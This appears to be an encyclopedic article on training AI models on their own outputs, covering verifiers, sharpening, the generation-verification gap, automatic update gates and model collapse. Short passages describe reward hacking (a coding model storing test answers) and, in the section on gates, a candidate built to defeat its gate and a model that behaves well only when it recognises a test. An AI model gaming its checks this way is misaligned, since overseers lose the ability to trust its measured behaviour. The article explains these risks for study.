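# Iterative self-improvement of AI models: training on their own outputs, and what it does to safety and capability

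## How a model is trained on its own outputs

Iterative self-improvement of an AI model means training it in repeated rounds on material that the model, or an earlier version of it, produced. In the most common form, a language model writes many answers to a set of problems, a check picks out the good ones, and the developer trains the model on those and repeats the process. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the growing interest: expert-written training data is scarce and expensive, and once a model nears human level at a task, it learns less from human corrections. The paper defines the loop as running without people labelling or correcting along the way, with each round building on the one before. A loop still counts as self-improvement if a separate teacher model or a checking program takes part.

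### Base models and post-training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting ordinary text, such as web pages, books, papers and code. This produces a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It includes alignment training, which aims to make the model follow human intentions and avoid harm.

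Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good public example because its makers released the data, intermediate versions and final weights. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on smaller, more selective collections. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors for the larger model, which has 32 billion weights. Post-training took about nine days.

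Those nine days were spent on three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. The order of the methods varies between models. *Olmo 3* uses SFT, then DPO, then RL, while *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of several open models before and after post-training, lists RL before DPO for Apertus 1.5.

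Base training and post-training overlap. The later part of Olmo 3's base training included instructions and worked chains of reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. An experiment that assumes such a base model has not seen this kind of data may therefore understate what it has already learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, but the report's definition of post-training also includes letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers.

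### The loop, step by step

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) ran a training loop that began with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small post-trained model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers. In the first round, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, 59,784 in all, choosing words with enough randomness that the eight differed. In some loops, the model also writes the problems. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), it writes new ones every round, and the system discards any that repeat earlier rounds.

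Next, a verifier judges the outputs. It can be a program, a proof checker, a person, a second model or the model itself. Zhang tried several verifiers on the same model's solutions. A program that only compared the final answer with the answer key passed 46,836 of them, or 78%. Majority voting, which needs no key and accepts whichever answer the model gave most often, passed 47,561, so at least 725 of the solutions it accepted were wrong. A stricter program that also recomputed the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps passed 30,983. Besides the wrong answers, it rejected solutions that had right answers but, as far as it could tell, bad working. In Zhang's illustration, a solution gives 9 × 5 as 50 and still ends at the correct 45. The program is cruder than "verifying reasoning" suggests, because it finds contradictions by matching strings of text and tolerates errors in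 up to a fifth of the sums it can read.

The simplest way to update the model from these verdicts is to run SFT on the solutions that passed. This is close to RL. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR* that if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the wrong answers drop out of the RL formula, leaving only the terms that raise the probability of correct ones. (Many RL methods subtract the average score first, so training also lowers the probability of wrong answers.) Zhang also tried DPO, pairing a solution that passed every check with one that reached the right answer but failed the checks on its working.

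Updates of this kind can carry a model a long way from where it started, and developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the new model's answers of log(new probability ÷ starting probability), and β sets the price. A model that has not changed pays nothing. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes log 10, about 2.3, each time the model gives it. At β = 0.1 that costs 0.23, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1. DPO has a β of its own, because it measures each answer's probability against the starting model's.

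The penalty is partly a defence against reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose a developer scores a coding model by whether its programs pass a fixed set of tests. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers will pass every test but be useless for anything else. Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning are a milder form of the same problem. Training in a loop makes the problem worse, because any flawed output the verifier wrongly accepts becomes training data for the model that generates the next round.

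Then the round starts over with the new weights. Zhang kept training the latest version each time. Zelikman and colleagues started from the original model each round and trained it on the newest data, to avoid overfitting (learning the quirks of a small data set). *On-Policy Self-Training* keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the main model's weights. This copy writes and checks the problems, so a change has to last across many updates before it affects the data.

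After five of Zhang's rounds, the strict program had raised accuracy on unseen GSM8K questions from 80.5% to 91.0%. With the program that checked only answers, accuracy peaked at 86.6% in round three and then fell to 85.8%. Keeping one random solution per problem, unchecked, lowered accuracy to 73.2%. That run also had far fewer training examples, so the lack of checking may not explain the whole fall. The amount of data is a less likely explanation for the gap between the two programs, because the strict one kept a third fewer solutions. Adding DPO raised accuracy from 91.0% to 91.2%, a gain much smaller than the one or two points by which Zhang's repeated measurements varied.

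### One round in numbers

Filtering out incorrect solutions also shifts the training set toward easier problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and succeeds on 60% of attempts at the easy problems and 5% of attempts at the hard ones. On average, it produces 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 correct solutions per easy problem and 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 per hard one. The filter keeps about 4,800 solutions to easy problems and 400 to hard ones, so easy problems make up about 92% of the new training set.

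The 400 solutions to hard problems also come from only about 34% of those problems, because all eight attempts at a hard problem fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. The other 660 or so problems contribute nothing to the round, even though the model can solve each of them one time in twenty.

The standard measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. On the full set of 2,000 problems, pass@1 is 32.5% and pass@8 is about 67%. A loop can raise pass@1 just by making the model reliably give answers it used to give occasionally, in which case pass@8 barely changes. Both mathematical analysis and experiments can help determine whether a loop can do more than that.

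Developers can reduce the bias towards easy problems in two ways, though neither helps with problems the model never solves. Keeping at most one solution per problem lowers the share of solutions that come from easy problems to 75%. Making 64 attempts per problem instead of eight produces at least one correct solution for 96% of the hard problems, but takes eight times as much compute.

### Which kinds of self-improvement change the model

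People use "self-improvement" for at least four activities, not all of which change the model's weights. Training on filtered outputs and training by self-play both change the model permanently. In self-play, a model or copies of it supply the opponent or the tasks. For example, one copy of a language model may write problems for another to answer.

A model can criticise and improve its own draft without changing its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from training by how long the feedback lasts, using the example of a coding agent. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, all with fixed weights. If a developer later trains the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same feedback changes the weights and therefore how the model behaves on later tasks.

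Yang and colleagues count revision as part of self-improvement, which makes sense for a whole system but can hide whether the model itself improved. Revision and self-training share a weak point, which Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, identify as the verifier: revision stalls when the verifier's scores rise but accuracy does not, and self-training fails when bad outputs get into the data. Tayal and colleagues note that self-criticism is especially vulnerable because a model cannot spot an error that comes from a gap in its own knowledge.

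The fourth activity is research, in which a model writes code, runs experiments or prepares data for its successor. This changes the successor but not the weights of the model doing the work. When each generation speeds up the building of the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The evidence on it comes mostly from the laboratories' own records.

### From checkers to language models

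Game programs ran such loops long before language models existed. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote it. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features of the board, 16 at a time from a list of 38. For self-play he split it into two players, Alpha, which adjusted its weights after every move, and Beta, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost about three times, the program made a drastic, arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring to get it out of a presumed dead end.

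The one thing Samuel fixed by hand in his checkers program was that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He observed that if this sign were reversed, the same learning procedure would make the program better and better at give-away checkers, which is the wrong goal.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, replaced the weighted list with a neural network. Tesauro (1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*) started the network from random weights and had it choose the moves for both sides. After each move, the update shifted the network's estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which was trained on recorded expert games. The strongest versions also used features that Tesauro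 had designed by hand. One of them, version 2.1, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe starting it with only the rules, the board and random weights. Before each move, the network guided a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the game's winner, as determined by the rules, and the improved network made the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe each pass as a small gain that also raised the quality of the next games. After three days and 4.9 million games,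 the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours, so imitating people had limited performance. They also tested the network from a longer, 40-day training run with and without search. It rated 3,055 on the Elo scale without search and 5,185 with it; a 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network kept improving because it was learning from much better play than it could produce alone.

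AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, scoring a loss −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. During training, 5,000 specialised processors generated games while 64 trained the networks. DeepMind used the same general method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

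Games suited the method for reasons Samuel had already listed. A game has a definite goal and exact, known rules, and he remarked that many economically important problems lack such rules. With exact rules and a definite goal, a program can simulate millions of games and score every one without error. The rule that decides who won is as reliable for superhuman players as for beginners. Self-play also supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage.

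Most tasks people give a language model have no fixed rule for judging the output. Exercises with an answer key come closest, and STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", used them. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a base model with six billion weights, and a few worked examples (ten for the commonsense questions). The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning that led to correct answers, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until scores stopped rising.

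On its own, this loop eventually stops improving the model, because the model learns nothing from questions it fails. STaR addressed this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that leads to it. It then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had produced the reasoning without help.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 68.8% without the hint step and 72.5% with it. Training GPT-J to give answers without any reasoning reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hint step accounted for little of the gain. Even by the end, fewer than 29% of the GSM8K training problems had supplied an example, the same shortage of hard problems as in the arithmetic above. The answer key was also a less reliable check than the rules of Go, because a model guessing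 among five options is right one time in five, and a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's loop, this one could not start from nothing, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to start it even on arithmetic.

### How researchers study these loops

Research on self-training and its side effects takes five main forms. Mathematical analysis can show what must happen to a training loop under certain assumptions, but not whether real training meets them. Controlled training runs can trace a difference in outcome to the one thing the experimenter varied, though usually in models far smaller than the leading ones. Comparisons of released models, before and after post-training or across developers, can show how the models people use differ, but seldom which of many changes caused the difference. Comparisons with people can show how closely a model's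 answers or writing match those of humans, but not whether they are correct. Laboratory records can show what happened in the largest projects, to the extent that the companies measured and published it.

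## What mathematical analysis says a closed loop can and cannot gain

When a model both writes the answers and judges them, nothing about the task enters the loop from outside. Such a loop is closed, and a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule out any gain from it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, set out the argument. Let X stand for whatever makes answers to the task right or wrong. The mutual information I(X; weights) is the number of bits by which knowing a model's weights would reduce uncertainty about X. The next round's training data come from the old weights plus some random numbers that have nothing to do with the task, and the new weights come from those data. It follows that

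I(X; new weights) ≤ I(X; old weights)

If a person's birthday was not in a model's training data, training the model on a thousand of its own guesses will bring it no closer to the date. In practice, a round of training on its own outputs usually loses information, because a finite sample leaves out rare content, which is how model collapse begins.

Yet models that train on answers they picked themselves often score higher. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information the weights contain, because a model may be making poor use of the information it already has.

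### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. A model can compute the probability of a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable complete answer is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss it. Suppose a model opens with "So" 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely continuations, and with "If" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Greedy decoding picks "So" and produces an answer with probability 10%, even though the "If" answer has probability 40%.

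Sharpening means training the model to give its highest-rated answers directly, without the search. Huang and colleagues score each answer y with a self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. In their main analysis it is

r(y) = log p(y)

where p(y) is the starting model's probability for that answer. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution gives each answer a new probability proportional to

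p(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

This is because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this distribution. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match. If r(y) is log p(y), the distribution is proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so a smaller β sharpens it more.

With β = 1/3, the power is 4. The table uses the example of a question to which the model gives three answers. In the second round, the updated model's probabilities serve as the reward.

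| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 58% | 89% |
| B | 35% | 34% | 11% |
| C | 25% | 9% | 0.05% |

The ranking never changes, so accuracy on this question rises only if A is right. If B is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 34% and then to 11%. If C is right, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds falls from 90% to 52% in one round. Over a set of questions, sharpening raises accuracy when the model's most probable answer is usually the right one.

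Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding will find a complete answer once its probability is above one half. Here one round of training is enough to bring A above that threshold, so training does not have to run until A is certain.

But probability is a crude measure of an answer's quality. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so short answers tend to score well, and with some models the most likely of 50 samples left out reasoning that the model needed. Majority voting avoids part of this problem by adding up the probabilities of all solutions that end in the same result. In tests without training, picking the most likely sample beat picking one at random for every model and task that Huang and colleagues tried, but it beat greedy decoding only for some.

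Sharpening also requires coverage, meaning that the starting model must already give good answers some probability, or they will never appear in its samples. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging 1 ÷ p(most likely answer) over questions. For each question, this is roughly the number of samples it takes to draw that answer once. For answer A it is 2.5. If the most likely answer has a probability of 40% on half the questions and one in a thousand on the other half, the average is about 501, almost all of it from the second half. In the worst case, any method that can only draw answers and read off their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this average, which can grow exponentially with answer length.

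Huang and colleagues also found that an RL method can avoid this limit by giving the model a bonus for trying unlikely answers. The method can work without coverage when the family of possible models has a simple enough structure. In their clearest example, which is stylised, anyone who could read the model's parameters could get the sharpened model by rescaling them. The result might also hold for real language models, which is worth testing.

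This measure concerns the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that, with most of their models, 50 samples included at least one correct answer for most questions. A better selection method than raw probability would therefore have had a correct answer to choose in those cases.

### The generation-verification gap

An obvious candidate is the model itself, if someone asks it to check its work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this helps with the generation-verification gap:

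gap = accuracy of the answers after filtering − accuracy of all the answers

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its own check accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, then 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.20) = 67% of the accepted answers are right. The gap is the 17-point gain over the original 50%. The relative gap is that gain divided by the room for improvement, here 50 points, or 33%. Song and colleagues filter within each question and then average over questions, so dropping hard questions cannot produce a gain.

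They measured the gap without training any model, which separates the value of the check from side effects of fine-tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. The main experiments used only base models, because post-training may already have included a round of self-improvement. They tried several kinds of check. In one, the model gave the probability that an answer was correct. In another, it wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

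On GSM8K, with the 1-to-10 score, the gap was about zero for a Qwen-1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and 2.5 points for the one with 72 billion, with no clear trend between those sizes. The relative gap rose more steadily, from about zero to 15%, and across model families it grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the compute used in base training. Larger models make fewer and subtler mistakes, so they have to check better to achieve the same gap in points. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, the gap widened with a stronger checker and narrowed with a stronger writer.

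Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, but their results are more mixed. With the probability check, a Qwen-2 model with 0.5 billion weights gained as much as 4.6 points. That check was erratic, though, and with a different cut-off the same model lost 6.6 points. Combining checks widened the gap for the 72-billion-weight Qwen-2 model. Three kinds of check each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.7.

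The gap depended on the task at least as much as on size. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion weights had gaps of about zero, while the 72-billion model had an accuracy of 9% and a gap of 17 points. Llama-3 70B, which is similar in size, gained nothing. Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve, but a model still has to be able to check it.

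Newer evidence qualifies the result for trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then asked the models both to give the answer and to judge whether a proposed answer was right. Every model learned to recognise the right answer before it could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than recognition. After training on a changed version of a fact, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Similarly, with real data such as old basketball scores, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised answers better than they recalled them for events with middling coverage in public text.

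So a gap for facts can exist, and it depends on how often the model met the fact in training. The gap is less useful to a closed loop than it sounds, because Davidson and colleagues gave the model the right answer to recognise, whereas a self-training loop can only filter what the model writes. If the model would recognise the answer but never produces it, filtering leaves no correct answer to train on, which is the coverage problem again.

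### Why the gain runs out

Song and colleagues then ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. With the probability check, it was nearly gone after one round. Part of the first-round rise in accuracy came from the 7- and 14-billion models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from judgement.

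The earlier example suggests why the gap closes. If the check always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then after one round of training on accepted answers, the model produces only answers that the check accepts. A second round removes nothing, so a third of the answers are still wrong. If the verdict were random each time, with the same 80% chance of accepting a right answer and 40% chance of accepting a wrong one, the odds of a right answer would double every round, and accuracy would rise from 67% to 80% and then 89%. Real checks fall between these two cases. Song and colleagues had models check the same solution 64 times. The larger models' verdicts hardly varied on most solutions, which puts those models nearer the first case, where progress stops early.

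The loop also reduced variety. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Questions like the one in the table would contribute to that fall when C is right, because training makes a rare correct answer rarer. To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the loop on the 7-billion model with other verifiers. Pass@k at large k no longer fell when they used the true answers as the verifier, but it still fell when they used the 72-billion model, because the stronger model also accepted wrong answers on some questions and training concentrated on them.

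A perfect verifier does not remove every limit, however. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a loop that checks each answer against the known solution and trains on whatever passes. With unlimited data, one round of this would make the model perfect, which plainly does not happen. They therefore ask what a limited number of questions can guarantee. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the next round's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

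1 − γ − A ÷ √(number of accepted answers)

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and A depends on how many models the training could produce and on the guarantee's confidence level. A better model gets more answers accepted, which shrinks the last term and raises the lower bound for the next round.

An example shows how this feedback levels off. Suppose γ is 0, A is 10, and the model attempts 2,500 questions once each. A model that starts at 30% gets 750 answers accepted, and its guaranteed accuracy rises to 63%, then 75%, then 77%, where it stays. A model that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 79%, so the analysis doesn't guarantee it any improvement. With 625 questions, the guaranteed accuracy falls every round from any starting point. For a model that starts at 30%, it falls to 27%, 23%, 17% and 2%. The guarantee is therefore more useful for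 tasks of moderate difficulty and large sets of questions. Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to training that moves from easy questions to hard ones, and find that this order helps most when difficulty increases in moderate steps.

Real accuracy could keep rising after the floor stops, but their experiments fit the pattern. Over three rounds on GSM8K with 2,400 questions, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7%, gaining less each round. With 600 questions, it fell to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5%. With the larger set and sixteen attempts per question instead of one, it reached 32.9%. On an easy set where the larger Qwen3-32B already scored 97.9%, training lowered the score to 96.7%. The GSM8K scores are far below the 76% that Song and colleagues recorded for an older model of similar size, so the two experiments differ too much to compare their absolute scores.

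### An automatic gate for updates

All these analyses assume that developers can tell whether an update helped. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption for systems that propose changes to themselves and use an automatic gate to accept or reject each one. It treats an agent as a computer program whose true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The gate must always reach a decision, and it must accept every real improvement and nothing else.

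No such gate exists. Suppose one did, and the current agent scores 0. Then someone could write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own complete code in this way.

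Even a weaker requirement cannot always be met. Suppose the gate only has to find an improvement in a list of proposals when the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. That code can put one candidate at the top that runs the gate's search and scores 1 only if the search does not choose it, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current agent. The gate then fails whether or not it chooses the top candidate. Making the gate random does not help either. If it errs at most a third of the time, a program can simulate all its coin tosses, add up the chance of acceptance and follow the more likely verdict, which gives a gate without randomness of the kind already ruled out. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate that defeats it harder to write, but that candidate still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person.

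Limiting the tests makes a guarantee possible again. If the gate gives every candidate at most T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals and limits the time for generating each, it can run them all and pick one that scores higher within T steps. The self-referring candidate no longer works as a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0. Moser and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check their theorems on the gate, the search through a list and limited testing, but not the argument about randomness or the result that follows.

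The gate now guarantees improvement only on the test, and the test score can rise while true performance falls. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update makes one task fast and breaks another, which raises the test score to 1 and lowers the true score to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5. Each update passed the gate because it raised the test score. This drift can happen without self-reference or an adversary, and a test with a longer time limit would reveal it.

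### Do real updates resemble these programs?

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about the gate comes close to restating Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. The gate theorem is a worst-case result. For every gate, some candidate defeats it, but the proof doesn't indicate how often training would produce such a candidate.

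Ordinary gradient-based training is quite different from this construction. It changes the weights in small steps towards a higher score and does not write a program that contains a copy of the gate. A language model with a cap on the length of its answers also always stops. Agents that write and run their own code come closer to meeting the premises, since their programs may run indefinitely and can call the tests that will judge them. Even there, the loop keeps candidates that pass, so it cannot select for the half of the construction that requires a candidate to be good when rejected.

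It is easier to imagine a model that behaves well in situations it recognises as tests and badly elsewhere, because it would need neither the gate's code nor an exact prediction of its verdict. The bounded gate doesn't protect against such a model, because its guarantee covers only tested behaviour.

Developers also don't need a gate that accepts every improvement. Rejecting some good updates wastes time and money, but a gate can avoid all false approvals by requiring proof. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected score. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, but that may be acceptable. Ordinary noise is a more immediate problem. When repeated measurements vary as they did in Zhang's runs, a gate that compares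 test scores will sometimes approve a useless update, even without any attempt to game the test.

Drift is the more realistic of the two worries. It requires only that an update can do harm in an area the test does not cover, and no practical test covers everything. But Moser and colleagues wrote their chain of programs by hand, and they leave open how fast drift could grow in a loop that adapts to its tests.

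### What information from outside changes

The inequality at the start of this section holds only while the loop is closed. If an outside signal S helps to decide what the model trains on, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(X; new weights) ≤ I(X; old weights) + I(X; S given the old weights)

The added term is the information the signal provides about the task beyond what the weights already contain. It can be small, since a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. A verdict carries about 0.29 bits for a problem the model solves one time in twenty, and none for a problem it never solves. The 59,784 verdicts in Zhang's first round could therefore have carried at most that many bits from the answer key, or about 7.5 kilobytes. That fits the view that verdicts mostly select among things the model can already do.

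The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a judge on its own verdicts, and each round it rejected more of the same set of outputs, until it rejected nearly all of them. Random errors do less damage because they tend to cancel over many examples. Another of their judges scored 1,000 answers 16 times each and gave the same verdicts every time for only 24% of them, yet RL with that judge still worked. Consistent biases add up instead, as happened with a training set whose correct solutions came from a wordy model and whose incorrect ones came from a terser model. The judge learned to reward length and style until they rebalanced the data.

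Li and colleagues count program execution as one of the outside signals. But a program's output follows from its code and input, so a learner with unlimited computing power could have worked it out, and by the standard measure the output carries no information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this measure is misleading for real learners. For example, the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training procedure fit in a short program, but the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about chess that nobody could learn just by reading the rules. They propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

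They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 steps of a simple rule that updates each cell based on its neighbours. Under one rule, the models learned everything quickly because there was little to learn. Under another, the result looked random and the models made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving and learned a good deal of structure, as measured by epiplexity. The three programs were almost identical and took the same computation to run. Computation can therefore create structure worth learning, but it may just as well create noise, and epiplexity does not show whether the structure will help with any particular task.

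On this view, running a program gives a language model new information in practice, because the model could not have predicted the output within its computational limits. With enough computation, it could work out alone whether its code passes a test. Experiments and users provide information that no amount of computation on the model's existing data could produce, such as how an untested material behaves under heat or which of two drafts a particular reader prefers.

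## Experiments that retrain models on unfiltered output, generation after generation

If nothing checks a model's outputs, each round of training can add small errors to those of the round before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses rare content, and by late collapse its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They trace this to three kinds of error. A finite sample misses some of the data, which is enough to cause collapse on its own. The model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

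### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest case is a bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw n samples and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. Its mean is the samples' average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average. Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. If each generation draws n samples from the latest curve and refits, the expected variance after k generations is

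original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. The fitted mean also drifts at random, and its expected squared drift equals the variance lost. Together, a hundred separate chains would therefore still cover roughly the original range, but each would cover only a small part of it.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance corrects the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the expected variance then stays constant while the variance of every chain shrinks to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, and a few chains with very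 large variances keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that definitions of collapse should describe a single chain, because developers cannot afford to train many chains and average them.

The same process removes rare words from a text. Suppose each generation is a new text of the same length, made by drawing words at random in the proportions they had in the previous text. A word that occurs once in the original has a 37% chance of being absent from the first copy and an 84% chance of being gone by the tenth, and once lost it cannot return. Suresh and colleagues prove a bound that gives a word occurring 1,000 times a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations of copying.

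Total collapse, in which only one word is left, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the expected time is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. In this toy model, the loss of rare content is the only practical concern. Real neural networks add the other two kinds of error, so they may degrade faster.

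### Keeping the old data

These calculations assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if the new data are added to the old instead. They used linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy measurements. Each fitted line then generates new measurements, with fresh noise, for the next fit.

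If the new measurements replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of expected squared error, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first fit. If the data accumulate, batch i makes up 1/i of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. Relative to the first fit's error, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

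| Generation | New data replace old | Larger synthetic sets replace old | New data join old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first fit's error. In the third column, each fit uses as much data as the accumulated pool would hold, but all of it comes from the latest model. More data therefore slows the growth in error, but keeping the old data stops it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same ceiling applies well beyond linear regression.

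Accumulating data also limits how much variance a fitted bell curve loses. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected loss never exceeds twice the loss in the first fit. If the first fit uses 100 real samples, at least 98% of the variance remains on average, however many generations follow.

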